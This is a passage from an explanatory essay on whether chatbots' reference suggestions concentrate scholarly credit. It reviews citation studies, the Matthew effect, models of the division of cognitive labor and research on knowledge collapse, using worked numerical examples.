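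Real references that a model suggested could matter far more than fabricated ones, because they are probably much more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), which covers a separate audit in *The Lancet*, quotes the research-integrity scholar Mohammad Hosseini. He calls wholly invented references "low-hanging fruit" and says the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that aren't wholly invented.

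Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the real references in papers that also contained unmatched ones. Compared with papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists, these papers cited authors who had published more and been cited more often. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that models also send credit to prominent people through real references.

But the comparison papers weren't matched for author experience, and authors who cite invented work tend to be newcomers. Newcomers know fewer obscure papers than experts do and have little earlier work of their own to cite, so they might cite famous names more often even without using a model. Reference lists that newcomers wrote before 2023 would show how much of the difference this explains.

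### AI methods and narrower research

A better-known study is about a different use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI as a research method. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that recognise images. The AI group would include a biologist who used such a network to count cells, but not one who asked a chatbot for references, unless the paper's title or abstract mentioned AI as a method.

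Hao and colleagues measured the range of subjects the papers covered by representing each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random samples of 1,000 papers and measured how far the most distant paper lay from the centre of its sample. This distance was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. They found that the availability of data was an important reason, since AI methods are easiest to use where data are plentiful.

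They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Scientists seemed to cite the same popular result while building less on each other's work.

Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers. These figures measure the credit that AI papers receive, not the credit that users of AI give. The gap may partly reflect age. The use of AI grew so quickly that a typical AI paper is much newer than a typical paper from the whole period, and many new papers have no citations yet, which raises the index. Unless the two groups had the same mix of publication years, some of the gap would appear even if readers treated both alike.

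The researchers call their results for the years since 2023 preliminary. Those results agree with the earlier ones, but they still concern research methods, so they can't show whether chatbots direct authors to famous sources.

### A study that found little change

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined vocabulary, topics, layout and team size in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends continued after 2022 much as before. Their only measure of citation is the number of references per paper, so the study doesn't show who receives the credit.

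The growth of reference lists changed differently from field to field. In computer science, the average list's growth slowed from about two references a year to 0.4 after 2022. In the health sciences, it sped up from 0.9 to 2.6 a year. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers may have started using language models to review the literature, but they didn't test this. Longer lists could spread credit to neglected papers or give more citations to the same few famous ones.

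They also found no general narrowing of topics after 2022. This and Hao and colleagues' finding can both be true, because only 0.75 percent of the papers Hao and colleagues studied used AI methods. Even if those papers covered a much narrower range of topics than the rest, the average for a whole science would hardly change.

### How the results can fit together

Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, and the steepest rise in invented references began in the middle of that year, so the two studies cover mostly different periods. In the later period, chatbots increasingly came with search and with agents that could assemble a reference list on their own. Nobody yet knows whether the typical adopter's preference for newer work persisted after this change. The comparison of readers from Bing and Google comes closest to testing a particular tool, but it covers only an early chatbot.

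The studies also concern different people. Comparing authors before and after adoption requires earlier papers, which excludes people who had never published. Many of those who cited invented work had published little or nothing. The study of adopters also excluded invented references, because the team counted only citations it could confirm as real, according to *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE).

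A small group of careless users could easily disappear in an average. Suppose that 95 percent of adopters cite work with 3 percent fewer citations than before, and that the other 5 percent copy a model's suggestions and cite work with 10 percent more. The average change is

0.95 × (−3) + 0.05 × 10 = −2.35 percent

which is almost exactly what Kusumegi and colleagues found. These shares are invented, and the explanation is only partly tested. Zhao and colleagues showed that the people who cite invented work are less experienced, but they didn't separate carelessness from the use of a model. For that, they would need to compare two groups of papers that both show signs of AI writing, one with invented references and one without. If carelessness is what matters, only the papers with invented references should favour prominent authors.

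Both patterns could appear in a single reference list, because the studies measure fame differently. Kusumegi and colleagues counted citations to the cited work, while Zhao and colleagues looked at the record of the person who wrote it. A new preprint by the famous professor from the protein example would have no citations, but the professor may have 50,000. Anyone who cites the preprint is citing newer, less cited work and also crediting someone prominent. Neither study applied both measures to the same references, although the data would allow it.

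Average citation counts also can't show whether credit is becoming more concentrated, because most of it could go to a few little-known papers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) calculates a Gini index of citations in computer science for each year. Researchers could do the same separately for citations by adopters and by other authors, using equal numbers from each group so that sample size doesn't distort the comparison.

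## Whether concentrated credit harms inquiry

If models give most of the credit to a few sources, research could suffer even when every answer is good. This argument assumes that models send many people to the same few sources, that those people read and use what the models suggest, that the work they pass over contains things worth finding, and that nothing else, such as stubborn specialists or better search tools, makes up for the loss.

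The argument fails if any of these premises is false, and each is open to doubt. Philosophers of science studied much of this long before chatbots existed, because they wanted to know whether researchers do better as a group when they don't all make the same choice.

### A hundred readers and one recommendation

Suppose a neglected paper contains a useful result, and 100 readers each have an independent 5 percent chance of checking it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

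1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

or 99.4 percent. If all 100 readers follow one shared recommendation, which has a 5 percent chance of naming the paper, the chance that anyone checks it is only 5 percent.

Each paper has five readers on average in both cases. With 1,000 such papers, independent readers would check about 994 of them, while readers following shared recommendations would check about 50 papers 100 times each and leave the other 950 unread. The harm comes from everyone making the same choice, so it could arise even if the recommendations did not favor famous work.

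But the shared recommendation does little harm unless a large majority of readers follow it. If half follow it and the rest choose for themselves, the chance that someone checks the paper is still 93 percent (1 − 0.95⁵¹). If 90 readers follow it, the chance falls to 43 percent.

The example's baseline of 99.4 percent is too high, because even readers who don't use chatbots share supervisors, review articles and search results, so they aren't independent. Chatbots also don't give everyone the same answer, and the pages they cite in live search vary a lot. On the other hand, different models tend to name many of the same sources, so switching to another chatbot may not help much. And if a model can't recall a paper without search, it has no chance of naming that paper for any user.

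The example also assumes that one reader is enough, but that reader has to see the value of the result and tell other people about it. Some ideas come to nothing unless many people work on them, and in those cases it could be better to send all 100 readers to one paper than to scatter them. Reading also takes time, and many neglected papers are probably not worth reading.

### Do people follow?

In the best-known experiment on shared popularity signals, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard. The researchers randomly assigned people to choose with or without seeing what earlier participants had chosen.

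A stronger social signal made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that "any other result was possible." For the many songs in between, much depended on what the first listeners happened to choose. This is like the early luck in Price's model of citation, except that the researchers could switch the social signal on and off.

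A citation count is a similar signal, and a model that has learned it from training text may pass it on without showing the number. But choosing a song is quick and mostly a matter of taste, while a scholar can check a paper against evidence and has a professional reason to do so. The experiment showed that people follow other people's choices, but it didn't measure how often scholars follow a chatbot's recommendations.

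Early adopters of language models cited slightly newer and less cited work, so most of them probably weren't copying references to famous papers from a chatbot. But the invented references in published papers show that some authors do copy from chatbots.

People can also follow a model without citing anything it names. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of films and then writes an article on the best film of all time. The writer may compose every sentence, so AI-text detectors wouldn't flag the article, but the films still come from the model's list. A chatbot that later searches the web could find the article and treat it as an independent opinion. The same thing happens when writers all rely on Google's top results, as the paper points out, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

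### Why some people should work on the less promising idea

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked whether people who each choose sensibly can make a poor choice as a group. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build physical models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. All the chemists therefore use X-rays, and in Kitcher's example they have still not found the structure.

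To find a better arrangement, he wrote the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it as

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on the first method is

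n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the methods have chances of 0.5 and 0.3. The formula then gives about 55 chemists for X-rays.

| Arrangement | On X-rays | Building models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Best division | 55 | 45 | 74% |
| Everyone wants the prize | 66 | 34 | 73% |

In the last row, each chemist cares only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to win it. This makes a crowded method less attractive, so some chemists switch. Because they want the prize, the chemists end up close to the best division among methods without anyone planning it.

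This doesn't always work. Some methods produce results only after enough people use them, so nobody gains by switching first, and a large community can get stuck with its current method. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once.

Kitcher's prize-seekers also need to know roughly how crowded each method is. He defends this assumption as an idealised version of the everyday sense that too many people are working on something. A student who gets a reading suggestion from a chatbot doesn't know how many other students got the same one, so crowding can't deter the student. If chatbots came to guide what people work on, they could weaken the mechanism Kitcher relied on.

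Reading a famous paper doesn't commit researchers to its method. Many cite it in the introduction and then take a different approach. Credit could therefore become much more concentrated with little change in how researchers divide their work among approaches.

Kitcher also gives a historical example of neglected work that proved worth keeping. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, and most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. A few, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing it. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if the evidence at the time was against them. However, we can't tell from such examples how much good work goes unread, because they are easy to choose in hindsight and nobody counts the abandoned theories that were wrong.

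### When everyone trusts the same result

When one study convinces nearly everybody, a correct idea can be neglected for decades, as happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that none could. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible bacterium well. The idea didn't get serious attention again until the late 1970s, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing it was right.

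Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) studied this kind of mistake with a computer model. Each simulated scientist repeatedly chooses between two treatments. The old one works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, but the scientists don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. After each round, they update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues in contact with them.

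An unlucky run of results can convince everyone that the new treatment is worse. They then stop using it, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups in which everyone saw all the results made this error more often than groups in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, though the ring took longer to agree. A third arrangement, the wheel, adds a central scientist whose results everyone sees, which makes it the most similar of the three to a field where everyone reads one famous scientist. Its reliability fell between the other two.

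In later work, Zollman argued for transient diversity, meaning that people should disagree long enough to test the alternatives properly and then agree. Either limited communication or stubbornness can produce it.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappeared. With ten scientists, the advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5 percent of the time or more. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring reached the right answer in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 percent of runs. However, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

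Less communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and treatments that are almost equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better solutions than keeping people uninformed, such as having scientists continue to explore both options or requiring more evidence to settle a question. They do accept that transient diversity is needed, as it was in all the models they discussed.

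None of these simulations models concentrated credit. In the fully connected group, everyone sees all the results, whereas people who read only the famous papers miss most of them. A field of such readers might combine the drawbacks of fully and sparsely connected groups, because a misleading result would reach everyone and they would have little other data to correct it. This is a conjecture on the evidence here, but someone could test it by changing Zollman's model so that everyone sees only the same few results.

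### Competent stars and lucky ones

Concentrated credit would do less harm if it went to the best work. Strevens (2006) argues in *The role of the Matthew effect in science* that the Matthew effect allocates credit fairly, even though scientists themselves think otherwise. It might be fair because a trusted name can lead other people to use a result sooner, so the same discovery does more good when a well-known scientist makes it. This would justify some extra credit for the famous scientist, but readers could still lose something by ignoring everyone else.

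Heesen (2016), in *Academic superstars*, shows that attention can become very unequal even if academics care only about reading valuable work, because small differences in the value of papers can produce large differences in how many people read them. Some papers may be more valuable because their authors are more competent, or because their authors were lucky.

A small example based on one of Heesen's shows how much luck can matter. Suppose 1,000 scientists each attempt an experiment ten times, and those who succeed every time become stars. For 900 average scientists, each attempt works 80 percent of the time. For 100 good ones, it works 90 percent of the time. The number of stars is then

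100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 good scientists

900 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 97 average scientists

Only about 26 percent of the stars are good scientists, although a good scientist is three times as likely as an average one to become a star. Heesen proves that this share can be as small as you like if good scientists are rare enough.

A reader with time for only one scientist still does better to choose a star, because 26 percent of the stars are good, compared with 10 percent of the whole group. But if every reader does this, nobody reads the other 65 good scientists. As with Kitcher's chemists, the best choice for each individual can be bad for the field.

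Heesen argues that the unequal attention is useful only if most stars are competent rather than lucky, because it then helps people find authors whose next paper will also be good. He concludes that nobody can tell whether most are competent, because competent and lucky stars have the same record. That seems too pessimistic about individuals, since each further success makes it less likely that a scientist is merely lucky. But it is a fair warning about fame that rests on one or two papers.

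### Knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson defines "knowledge collapse" as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which quotes this definition, points out that similar answers are harmless in themselves but become a problem when a few models supply much of what people read. This is a real possibility because asking a chatbot is easier than going to a library.

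Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested whether the range of information in models' answers is shrinking. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, such as requests for an essay on democracy. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim makes up 70 percent of the total and three others make up 10 percent each, the score is about 2.6. Like the inverse of the HHI, the score is a number of equally common items, but it gives more weight to rare ones.

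Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, meaning their answers were more varied, except in the Qwen family. But every model scored lower than a collection of up to 40 web pages from a Google search on the same topic. These collections averaged 3,110, while the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. Giving models search results raised their average score from about 940 to about 1,600.

Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, but Smith and colleagues found that larger models recalled papers that were less famous. A model can therefore recall more sources and still produce a narrower range of claims.

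The study is about claims rather than credit, and Wright and colleagues left out prompts that asked for references. False claims raise the score as much as true ones. The comparison with Google would matter most to someone who reads dozens of pages, and a person who would have opened only the first result might learn more from a chatbot's answer. Still, the results suggest that a whole population that switched from search to chatbots would come across a narrower range of claims, though the gap was smaller for the newest models.

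Models omit some kinds of information more than others. For topics connected with eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The English version was significantly better represented for five of the countries, and the local version for none. The prompts were in English, so prompts in other languages might produce a different result.

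Whether narrower answers lead to a collapse depends on how people respond to them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI system that itself follows the population's average. The simulations test Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on other people continuing to learn for themselves. The paradox remained when the AI was added, but it disappeared when people who had copied something that failed then learned for themselves.

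*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which AI replaces human effort without renewing the knowledge that the effort used to produce. The model predicts a collapse, but this prediction depends on how much less effort people make once they have AI, which nobody measured for the model. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, an assumption the paper calls increasingly hard to sustain.

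*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes offsetting the loss with a variety of models, though the benefit would be limited because models favour some of the same sources. A few people who choose their reading independently may also help a great deal. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists exploring a landscape of possible research approaches. They found that mavericks, who avoid what others have done, made followers more productive, and that a mixture of the two was ideal in many areas of research. A field could therefore tolerate many people reading what a chatbot recommends, provided that some others don't.

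Two essays argue that AI will nevertheless make the Matthew effect worse. In LSE Impact's *The Matthew effect in AI summary*, Jefferson Pooley argues that research tools learn from a literature in which attention is already unequal and carry that inequality into their summaries. According to Feedbagel's summary of the essay, *AI research tools risk entrenching academic biases through the Matthew effect*, Pooley expects the tools to reproduce and amplify existing hierarchies in ways that are hard to audit. The point about auditing is strong, because anyone can look up a citation count, but a summary doesn't show which papers it left out. The prediction of amplification has good support when models write references from memory, but much less when they search.

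Schrepel (2026), in *The Matthew Effect at Scale*, expects the same outcome for a different reason. AI makes papers easier to write, so more of them compete for the same attention, and established scholars gain most. If Schrepel is right, credit could become more concentrated even if chatbots recommended sources evenly.

### What people gain from reading the same things

Shared references are useful because people who have read the same few papers can refer to a method by name without explaining it, and newcomers know where to start. A famous paper can still be wrong, but its mistakes are more likely to be found because more people read it. If each reader has a 1 percent chance of noticing an error, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 readers will notice it, compared with 5 percent for five readers.

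Disagreement can also last too long. According to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, the things that keep a community diverse can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Once it was clear that bacteria cause most ulcers, patients were better off if every doctor read the same papers.

A shared list therefore helps more with some questions than with others. Someone who wants a reference for a standard statistical test loses nothing if everyone else gets the same one. The case for variety is much stronger when a question is still open, or when the user wants to know what other people have missed.

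### Unfairness without any loss to science

In the example of the two laboratories that solved the same protein, biology loses nothing if everyone reads the professor's paper, because both papers report the same structure. The young group still loses citations that might have helped its members get jobs and grants. Overlooked authors can therefore have a fair complaint even if concentrated credit doesn't harm inquiry.

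Such complaints are much older than language models. Rossiter found so many cases of women scientists being ignored, denied credit or forgotten that she considered the pattern systematic. She noted that scholars had documented the same thing in medicine, art history and literary criticism.

Leaving someone out isn't always unfair, though. The French Academy has only forty seats, and Descartes, Molière and Rousseau never had one. An answer with room for three references must also leave out good work. If two papers deserve a citation equally, a model could treat them fairly by naming each half the time. Naming the same one every time is harder to defend, even though each answer is correct.

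A reader who wants one good source owes nothing to less famous authors and does them little harm by choosing the famous one. A company whose chatbot makes the same choice for a million readers has far more influence over who gets credit, so it may have a duty that no single reader has.

Helping science and being fair to authors can also require different things. Suppose a chatbot leads a biologist to the young group's paper, and the biologist uses its data but cites the professor out of habit. Science benefits because the neglected work gets used, but the young group still gets no credit.
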